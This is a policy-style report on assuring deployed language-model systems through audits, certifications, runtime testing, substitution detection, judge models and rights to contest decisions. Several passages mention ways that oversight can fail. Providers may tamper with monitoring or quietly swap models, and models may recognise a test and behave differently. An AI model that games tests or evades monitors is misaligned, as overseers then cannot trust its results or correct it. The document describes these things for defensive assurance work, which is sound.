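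| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
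| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable, and said auditors had already carried out early examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates. They recommended AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000,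 AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year.

AAL-1 is a modest standard. An auditor would typically conclude that they found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such work an audit. AAL-1 still goes a little beyond black-box testing, since the auditor can see the model's word probabilities and switch the filters off.

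AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor must check whether the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor would do this partly by looking for a statistical signature in the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still don't know the limits of such methods and have barely studied whether a changed system prompt or filter can be detected this way. So an AAL-2 audit could give the housing office fairly good evidence about the weights, but weaker evidence about the filters unless the auditor also inspected the company's deployment records.

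The highest levels of assurance are for situations where a mistake would have severe consequences and the parties don't trust each other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. To find secret training runs, auditors would need an account of how the company used all its computing hardware, much as a financial auditor looks for money missing from the books. The techniques for this are immature.

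### The company, the model and the application

All four levels describe audits of developers. Mökander and colleagues also cover applications, with separate audits of governance, model and application. They mainly recommend coordinating these audits so that each starts from the findings of the others. For example, if a model audit found that a model tends to lose details in the middle of long documents, anyone auditing the housing office's tool would know to test it with long files. If the application audit then found that the model was dropping medical evidence, the developer's auditor could ask whether the company had a way to receive such reports and act on them.

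Mökander and colleagues leave open who should do the audits and how to ensure that someone acts on the results. The coordination they propose also depends on auditors sharing findings, which may be difficult when the full report on a developer is confidential and a housing office's auditor sees only the public summary.

Brundage and colleagues favour examining the whole company, because its governance affects how far an auditor can trust everything else it provides. They also say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. They are right about hidden faults, which the housing office's auditor would have little chance of finding, but the requirement is too strict for what matters most to the claimant, which is how often the office's tool leaves out hospital letters. An auditor can measure that without knowing how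 the developer trained the model, and the result holds until someone changes the system.

Taking the deployer's perspective, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing only the underlying model cannot establish that a configured system is under proper control. AIUC sells assessments of such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the housing case supports it because the prompt, the search for documents and the officer's approval all lie outside the model.

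Auditing a model's developer calls for different evidence than auditing its customers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, an auditor checks that a developer's audit policies cover retraining and automated updates to the model. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* focus more on whether a customer's contracts with its suppliers provide for audits, and on how the customer monitors employees' use of AI tools.

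Checking policies and contracts does not show how the application behaves. AIUC describes a fuller assessment, using the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The assessor looks at the settings that limit what the agent can do, reads the records of what it did, and then tries to make it break the rules. In the housing office, the rule might be that every summary must mention every medical letter. The assessor would check the prompt and the document search, compare past summaries with their files, and run new files designed to make the system fail. Firms such as BSI, a British standards and certification company, already sell independent tests of a customer's adapted LLM for quality, safety and fitness for purpose.

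### What the existing certificates cover

A buyer who wants assurance today is more likely to find a certificate than an audit report. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, to make them competent and consistent. Accreditation bodies approve those firms. The American body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

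A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an organisation has a system for managing AI and that a qualified outsider has examined it, but it does not show how any particular model behaves. A supplier to the housing office could hold one, with a named person responsible for accuracy and a procedure for handling errors, even if nobody had ever counted the missing hospital letters.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, dates from 2025 and involves tests of behaviour. It has more than 50 requirements on subjects such as security, privacy and reliability. *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, a certified company that sells a customer-service agent, describes the process. The company seeking certification first defines which product the certificate will cover. The next steps are collecting evidence about the company's policies and technical safeguards, testing the product, fixing any weaknesses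 found, and issuing a report and certificate. The process takes four to ten weeks.

AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited firm such as Schellman gathers the audit evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, which audits a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the product undergoes new technical tests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of what outside testers must look for each quarter, including bias, deception, high-risk advice and answers outside the product's intended purpose.

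Regular retesting is better than a single inspection, but quarterly tests could still miss entire versions of an LLM. The DeepSeek alias that Abraham and Bucknall tracked moved to a new release about every eight weeks on average, so a version could be released and replaced between two tests.

An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that one product had certain safeguards and went through certain tests. It does not cover the company's other products, and Fin itself says the certificate does not guarantee safety. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. Some requirements on safety and effects on society call for judgement, and a vendor may be able to meet them with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the audit covered and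 to see the latest quarterly results. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance, which raises a separate worry about its independence.

AIUC-1's reliability tests check for invented statements and unsafe actions, so they would not catch a summary that leaves out a hospital letter from the housing office's file. The standard also allows tests for other high-risk outputs that a company has identified, so a supplier could add a test for missing evidence if it had already recognized that risk.

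### How far the comparison with accounting holds

The argument for AI audits relies heavily on the comparison with financial audits, but the two differ in important ways. A financial auditor checks sums of money against detailed accounting standards and has established ways to decide whether an error is large enough to matter to investors. There is no comparable unit for measuring the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. If two competent auditors disagreed about whether that risk was low, they would have no agreed way to settle the question.

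Auditors also have few criteria to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws mostly require developers to have policies. An auditor may therefore have little to compare a company with except its own promises, and a company that promises little will find it easy to pass. NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) describes a report by two accountancy bodies that urged accountants to help develop criteria for AI assurance.

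Defenders of auditing can reply that accountants already give opinions on things other than money. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems, such as those that keep customers' data secure. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and in October 2026 it opened a public consultation on revising them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, expects the new version to cover AI. So a profession can start with imperfect criteria and improve them. Accounting firms are already entering the market for AI assurance. PwC UK has launched a service that includes formal assurance over companies' AI controls (PwC UK, 2025), and the AICPA has joined AIUC to offer a combined examination (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance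 Certification*).

A second reply is that much of an AI audit needs no measure of safety. An auditor can check whether a company did in fact run the tests it described, follow its own rules before a release, and serve the model it tested. Outsiders currently have to take the company's word on all three. Checking them would be worthwhile even if nobody could say exactly how safe the model was.

These replies work for claims about what a company did, but not for a general verdict that a model is safe, which auditors should avoid giving. The public tends to believe that a clean financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues hope that stating an assurance level will prevent the same misunderstanding about AI, though a reader would have to know what a level such as "AAL-1" leaves out.

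The comparison with accounting fits an audit of a single application better than an audit of a developer's claims about catastrophic risk. An auditor could test the housing office's tool on invented files and count the hospital letters it missed, and a second auditor could repeat the test and expect a similar figure. They would still lack a standard for how many missed letters are too many. AIUC would leave that decision to the institution that uses the system, which here is the council that also decides whether to house the claimant.

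## The case for runtime testing: how to measure a live system

An auditor who counts the hospital letters missing from the housing office's summaries measures the tool as it was that week. The figure holds until someone changes the tool or officers start giving it different files. Supporters of runtime testing want the counting to continue as long as the tool is in use. They also want testers to test the system officers use, with its prompt, filters and document search in place.

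### Why test a system that has already passed

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gives two examples of models that changed after release, both from 2025. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times, because of rogue employees or bad updates. Tests before release could not have caught either problem, since both began afterwards.

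A system can also get worse without being changed. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, points out that a model that passed its assessment may break the rules as soon as users make requests the assessors did not expect. The housing office's tool might do well on ten-page files, then start losing letters when the council begins scanning whole medical histories into them. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system stays compliant because it once passed.

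Pinacho-Davidson wants scrutiny to move to the application. The idea comes from computer security, where "zero trust" means trusting no component by default and checking whatever can be checked. The application is also where harm reaches particular people and where national laws and institutions can respond.

Pinacho-Davidson proposes a two-stage framework. In the black-box stage, automated tools such as Garak and Promptfoo run many hostile conversations with the model. These tools normally report how many tests the model failed. Pinacho-Davidson would add a severity score modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rank software flaws. A harmful answer counts as less severe if it takes an elaborate trick to get it, so the tools would start with ordinary questions and gradually apply more pressure. A first estimate of risk then takes into account facts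 about the users, such as their age, and the sector, since a wrong answer can do more damage in health care than in most other fields.

In the grey-box stage, testers refine that estimate using the institution's own rules, documents and known problems. They check whether answers are complete and agree with the institution's sources, and whether the document search found the right material. To test the housing office's system, they would need to know that a hospital letter can decide a case, which a general scan of the model would not reveal.

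Each important answer would also come with a signed report listing the sources the system retrieved, the components it used and the main events in the process. The digital signature makes it hard to alter the report unnoticed or to deny having issued it. Like the records that AIUC recommends, the report could show whether the search had found the claimant's hospital letter. It might not show why the model left the letter out, and a signature can't guarantee that the system recorded everything. The framework is a proposal with no trial and no worked scores, so it is unclear whether two testers would give the same system the same rating.

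### Fixed prompts on a schedule

In the simplest method, the housing office runs invented files through the whole system each week, counts the summaries that leave out the hospital letter, and compares the count with earlier weeks.

The main difficulty is that rare failures take many files to find. Suppose the tool loses the letter in one file out of every thousand. Its chance of handling 3,000 files in a row correctly is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An office that sees no failures in 3,000 files can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when no failures appear, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of files. Fifty files without a failure rule out only rates above about 6%, so a tool that loses one letter in twenty could still pass.

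Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a council that handles 3,000 applications a year might lose about three letters, while a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail on a thousand of them. The calculation also assumes that the test files resemble the real ones. The method offers little protection against a criminal who searches for the one prompt that works, so it suits frequent, local harms better than rare, severe ones.

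Noticing that a system has got worse takes large samples too. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. The office wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of files it needs in each period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a jump from 1% to 10% would take only about 100 files per period. An office that tested fifty files a week would probably notice that the tool had broken, but not that its failure rate had doubled. If it made the comparison every week, it would also get two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test after a bad result before acting on it.

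Testers can reuse the same files or write new ones. Reusing files makes a change easier to spot, because the office can see exactly which ones used to pass and now fail. But running fifty files sixty times covers fewer cases than running 3,000 different files, and the office learns little about kinds of file that the fifty do not include. A sensible office would keep a fixed set for comparison and add new files to estimate the overall rate.

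Researchers first used this method on ordinary benchmarks. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several of them and found that its behaviour had shifted over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this took thousands of queries, and that the versions were publicly known to be different. It also describes DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. The project ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, evidently too much for a volunteer but a small sum for a company or a regulator.

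Average scores can also miss a real change. Companies that host models sometimes "quantise" them, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to make the models cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark at full precision and 77.8% after quantisation. Systems with nearly the same average can still disagree about individual cases, as Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed. Cai and colleagues add that a dishonest host could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The host would find it much harder to recognise invented housing files that the office keeps private.

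### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A second method tests whether the model is still the same one and does not assess the quality of its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same source. One set comes from the service being tested and the other from a reference, which can be a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same service at an earlier date.

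The tester sends both sources the same prompts with the same settings and collects several answers to each, because a model usually words its answer differently each time. The tester then compares answers position by position and counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) match. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within one set. If answers from different sets match less often, the tester checks whether the gap could be due to chance by shuffling all the answers into two random groups many times and measuring the gap each time. If hardly any of the random gaps are as large as the real one, the sources probably differ.

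Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to the companies, they counted a service as different only if it differed from the model at both of two commonly accepted levels of precision. Of the 31 services, 11 failed. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than $1.

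One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose his role in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the work.

A failed test shows that a service differs from the reference, not that it is worse. Gao and colleagues could mark answers to programming tasks automatically, and on those tasks the size of the difference correlated moderately with the gap in accuracy. Programming and instruction prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages did, which is a good reason for a housing office to test with housing files.

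Cai and colleagues tried to defeat methods for detecting swapped models and often succeeded. Programs trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's did no better than chance. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and a system prompt telling it that it was Llama often changed the answer. The test designed by Gao and colleagues rarely detected quantisation in smaller models. It worked better on larger ones, but not if the host used the quantised version for only a fifth of the answers. The test is therefore good at catching a host that swaps models carelessly, but much weaker against one that tries to hide the swap.

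#### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services report the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words, as logarithms ("log probabilities"). These contain far more information than the text. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities. Identical requests give slightly different numbers, partly because the server is also handling other requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In trials it could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

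The researchers watched 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year of observation. None were at OpenAI. All but three of the 37 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the weights. Nobody outside the companies can confirm most of these changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier changes, two companies did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

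Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, so in 2026 they published a method that needs only text. It searches for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model will usually make one of those words more likely than the other.

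To find such prompts, the tester sets the model's randomness to its minimum, sends many short prompts three times each, and keeps the minority whose first word of output varies. The tester samples each of these 50 times as a reference, and later sends five of them three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely first words, an unchanged model will give the same one all three times in about one case out of four. One prompt is weak evidence, but an unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about once in a thousand tries.

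The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 services. In an earlier, separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's change log, which shows that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year. The trial covered only fairly cheap services, so the rate may differ for the leading closed models.

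Models asked to pick a random number pick some numbers too often, and those numbers differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses biases of this kind to identify a model from many one-token answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with hosts that substitute another model for only some requests. It also warns against false accusations, because an honest host may choose its own randomness settings, default system prompt or software, usually without documenting them. A test that compares the service with a single reference copy can mistake any of these choices for a different model.

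A regulator that wants to accuse a host of fraud must rule out harmless explanations for a change. The housing office need not, because a new default prompt could lose hospital letters as easily as a new model could. For the office, a cheap change detector is best used as a signal to rerun its invented files. Chauvin and colleagues recommended much the same use for their 2025 method.

None of these tests can fully establish whether the model in service is the one the developer tested, a question the system card also leaves open. A tester can download the weights of an open-weight model and compare the service against them. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare the service with its own past behavior. If the developer had been serving a snapshot other than the tested one since launch, the tests would not detect it.

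Hardware offers a stronger check. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement identifying the code and weights loaded there. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, running a model this way reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and the host has to agree to take part.

### Scoring real use with a judge model

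Invented files test only for problems somebody thought of. The third method is to examine real answers, either all of them or a random sample. People can do this well but slowly, so many systems use a judge model, an LLM that scores another model's output.

Dussert's free software, govllm, shows how this could work. The operator chooses criteria, such as privacy and human oversight, and gives each a weight and a minimum score. After each answer, a judge model reads the question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The software combines these scores into a weighted total, but a model that falls below the minimum on any criterion becomes ineligible for that kind of task, even if its total is high. A new model must pass a set of trial questions and get a person's approval before it enters service. If its scores later fall too far, the software suspends it automatically.

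Dussert also proposes sending an answer to a person when judges disagree about it, since disagreement may mean that the rule itself is unclear. The idea is attractive, but it works only when several judges score the same answer. In live use, govllm has a single judge for each criterion, and all the judges score the same answer only in a separate comparison mode.

The judges did poorly in trials. Dussert wrote or collected 49 cases, each with four yes-or-no questions and an answer key, and used them to test four small models that can run on a laptop. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, the best judge answered correctly 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%, where guessing would get about 50%. Changing the order of the questions lowered the best judge's score on privacy by 25 percentage points. The worst judge's explanations almost always matched its scores, so a reader who checked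 whether its reasoning was coherent would have trusted it.

Giving each criterion to the judge that was best at it raised agreement to 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert picked the judges and scored the panel on the same 49 cases. The results are also very uncertain, because there were only about ten cases per criterion. Dussert has not tested on real traffic whether the method detects falling scores. Larger models might well make better judges, but the best of them run on other companies' servers, so a council would have to send its applicants' medical details there.

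Even a good judge gives misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, which is far better than any of Dussert's judges. The table shows what happens with 10,000 summaries.

| True failure rate | Bad summaries | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
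| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

At a true failure rate of 1%, more than two thirds of the flags are wrong because good summaries far outnumber bad ones. The flags may still be useful, since an officer can find 90 of the 100 bad summaries by reading the 288 flagged files instead of all 10,000. But an office that published the judge's raw figure would report a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

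The office can correct for this if it knows how often the judge errs. It subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of summaries flagged, then divides by the difference between the judge's flag rates for bad and good summaries: (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small changes in those rates. If the judge began to flag 2.5% of good summaries and the office still assumed 2%, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 1.6% although the tool was no worse. A judge model can change without notice, so the office needs to keep it on a fixed version and test it regularly. It can also use the invented files for these tests, because it already knows which summaries of them are bad.

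### What a tester needs

To tie a result to a particular system, the tester needs a stable name for the model version, which not every provider offers. The office also needs its own record of every change to the prompt, filters and document search. If failures rise in June, the office can use both to help work out whether the developer's update or the office's new prompt caused the rise.

Tests on real use also need logs of the system's inputs and outputs. These are some of the most sensitive records a housing office holds, covering illness, debt and domestic violence. Govllm avoids sending them to anyone else by running entirely on the operator's own machines. An office could also limit the number of files it samples, remove names, restrict who can read the logs and delete them after a set time. It can't delete them too soon, though, because an applicant who asks for a review may need them.

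Like an auditor, the office should set its limits before it sees any results. It might decide to suspend the tool if the tool misses three letters in one week's test. This rule requires the office to state openly how many missed letters it will accept.

#### Permission to test

Outside testers may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of service of nine model companies and found that six restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter independent testers. Only Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which they could try to apply to testers. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

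The figure of six is a count of clauses that might deter someone, not of cases in which a company stopped an auditor. Unlike OpenAI, a council checking its own summaries is not a direct rival of Anthropic. Researchers have tested many commercial services and published the results. The clauses are more likely to worry a small research group that can't afford a legal dispute, or a firm that sells both audits and AI products. A tester who depends on an account also has reason to be careful, since the company can close it.

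Abraham and Bucknall propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. A legislature would need to word the commercial-purpose condition carefully, because it could exclude the paid auditors that supporters of external assurance rely on. A company that knows a test is coming could give the tester special treatment, so it would be safer to require notice after the test but before publication.

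#### When a change should prompt a new test

Weekly tests suit an office with one tool, but nobody can repeat every safety evaluation of a large model each week. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for repeating them, in place of the vaguely defined "material" changes in current rules.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous ability | A full new evaluation |
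| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | A logged disclosure within a set time |

This is more practical than AIUC's list of changes, under which even a small prompt edit could bring the assessor back. Here, a small edit leads only to a log entry. The scheme is partly circular, since a company has to run some tests to find out whether it must run the full set. The lightweight change detectors could help by showing when those first tests are worth running.

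Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. They expect companies to tune their models to any fixed set of prompts and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Models that recognise a test and behave differently would be a further problem.

The triggers would bind the companies that provide models, not the housing office, but the office could still use them. If it learned from an entry that the provider had changed a filter on 3 June, it would know to rerun its files on 4 June. If the rerun showed that letters were going missing, someone at the council would need the authority and the duty to suspend the tool. That person should also reopen the refusals issued since the last good test, because the applicants could not know that the tool had changed.

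## The case for contestability: what a real right to challenge requires

Reopening old refusals helps applicants only once the housing office has noticed a fault. Suppose the tool passes its weekly tests and nobody has noticed one. If the office decides 95% of its 3,000 claims a year correctly, 150 people still get a wrong decision, and the office can't tell from the accuracy rate who they are. A claimant who sent in a hospital letter and then reads that the council found no evidence of illness knows she is one of them.

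Affected people also know things that no test or audit contains. An auditor can check a summary against the file, but only the claimant can point out that the file contains somebody else's diagnosis. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its reason for requiring a route of appeal wherever an AI system affects people's rights. It would score each use of a system on six properties, including monitoring, accountability and contestability, and withhold approval if any one were missing, so excellent test results could not make up for the lack of an appeal.

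Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, base the legal case for contestability on due process, the principle that an authority must tell people about a serious decision against them and hear their side. American proposals for regulating AI had mostly dealt with whole systems, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban also want individuals to have a right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies.

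Reviews cost money, and enough of them could use up the savings that led the office to buy the tool. Reviewers may also trust the tool too much and side with it against the applicant. And people aren't always more accurate than the tool, so having a mediocre reviewer redo every decision might add mistakes. But a review on request covers only cases where the applicant thinks something went wrong, and she can supply evidence that wasn't considered the first time.

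Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest in two ways. The first is whether the law fixes details such as notice and deadlines in advance, or only declares that the right exists and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The second is whether the law guarantees only a procedure or also gives the person grounds on which she can win. English homelessness law gives the claimant both fixed deadlines and a ground, since serious illness can establish a priority need. If she had only a right to a review, the reviewer could confirm a refusal without testing it against any standard.

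### The parts of a working challenge

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Lyons and colleagues' model of the process. The system makes a decision, and the person learns of it, learns that she can contest it, gets an explanation and has a way to start a challenge, which leads to a review. A working right also needs things before and after this sequence, and the housing claimant would lose her case if any part were missing.

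The office needs to tell her that it used AI. Otherwise she will assume that an officer read the hospital letter and found it unconvincing, and she will argue about how ill she is when the problem is that nobody saw the letter. A general statement on the council's website is easy to miss, so the notice should come with the refusal.

An applicant needs reasons to know what to dispute. If she is told only "You are not in priority need", she can't tell what to challenge, but if she is told "we found no evidence of a serious health problem", she can point to her medical letter. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) separates contesting a decision from "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision as correct and asks what she could change to get a better one. Recourse doesn't help someone whose first application should have succeeded.

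The reasons must cover the officer's part in the decision as well as the model's. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a human decides with a machine's advice, the affected person also needs to understand how the human used that advice. An error may also come from outside the model. If the office's scanner turned the hospital letter into a blank page, even a perfect account of the model's workings would not reveal that.

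A preserved record lets the reviewer check what happened. Without one, the claimant can say she sent the letter and the office can say it considered everything, but nobody can show what the summary contained.

She also needs standing, which is a legal right to bring a complaint. She has no contract with the model's developer, so she must be able to bring her complaint against the council. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that a system's provider should not be able to choose which complaints a reviewer may hear. Otherwise, a company could allow complaints about typing errors and exclude those about its model.

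The reviewer must have the power to overturn the refusal, because otherwise they cannot correct a mistake even if they have time to read everything. They must also read the original file, because even a senior officer who reads only the summary used for the first decision will probably make the same mistake.

The claimant's deadline must give her enough time to find advice and collect evidence, and the council's must be short enough that its answer is still useful, because a correct decision is a poor remedy if she has already spent a year on the streets. She also needs somewhere to sleep during the review, so even a quick one can be inadequate if the refusal stays in force until it ends.

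The remedy must undo the harm, so the council must add the missing letter to her file and decide her claim again. It should also correct its other records, or the old summary may turn up in her next application.

Finally, someone has to find out why the summary omitted the letter and whether the same thing happened to other applicants. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to a single decision can uncover a systemic error. That helps other applicants only if the reviewer records the cause and reports it to someone who can change the tool. Otherwise each applicant has to discover the same fault herself, and those who don't challenge their decisions may stay homeless.

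Much of this has to be in place before the first case. An office that buys a tool with no log can't create the record later, when a claimant asks for it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports Marco Almada's definition of contestability "by design", which requires builders to let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. The framework by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues combines technical features, such as explanations and a way to request human review, with working practices, such as quality checks after launch and outside oversight.

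Konrad and colleagues propose publishing how long challenges take and how they end, to show whether such arrangements work. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) offers a scale with more than twenty measurable criteria. A system could score well overall and still fail, however, because a clear notice and a quick reply are worth little if the reviewer can't change the result.

### What the law provides

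Most laws on automated decisions apply only if the machine played a large enough part in the decision. A dispute about a hospital letter may therefore begin with how closely an officer followed the machine's recommendation.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can obtain | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest | May 2018 |
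| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases such a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | August 2026 in the original text; the main high-risk rules now start in December 2027 |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision had no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a way to contest | February 2026 |
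| California, automated-decision regulations | A covered business makes a significant decision without human involvement | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An output materially influences a consequential decision that goes against the person | An explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | 1 January 2027 |

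#### Europe and the United Kingdom

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, treats the right to contest in Article 22 as the GDPR's highest protection against automated decisions. The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not cover a case that an officer really decides. The express right to contest also covers only decisions that rest on a contract or on the person's explicit consent. Where a statute authorises an automated decision, as it might for a public housing office, the statute has to supply the safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.

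The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation could count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA produced a number for another company, and it is uncertain whether the ruling covers a written summary generated and read within the same office.

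In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check classed her as a credit risk. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims that information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

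An explanation of that kind would help the housing claimant, even though it sounds like advice for her next application. If the office told her that evidence of a serious illness would have changed the result, she would know it had overlooked the evidence she sent.

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision, so it avoids the problem with "solely". The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. But the act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, and the supplier of a summarising tool might claim that exemption. Article 86 also entitles the person to an explanation but not to a new decision. EU legislators postponed the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter, so it is unclear whether anyone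 can rely on it before December 2027.

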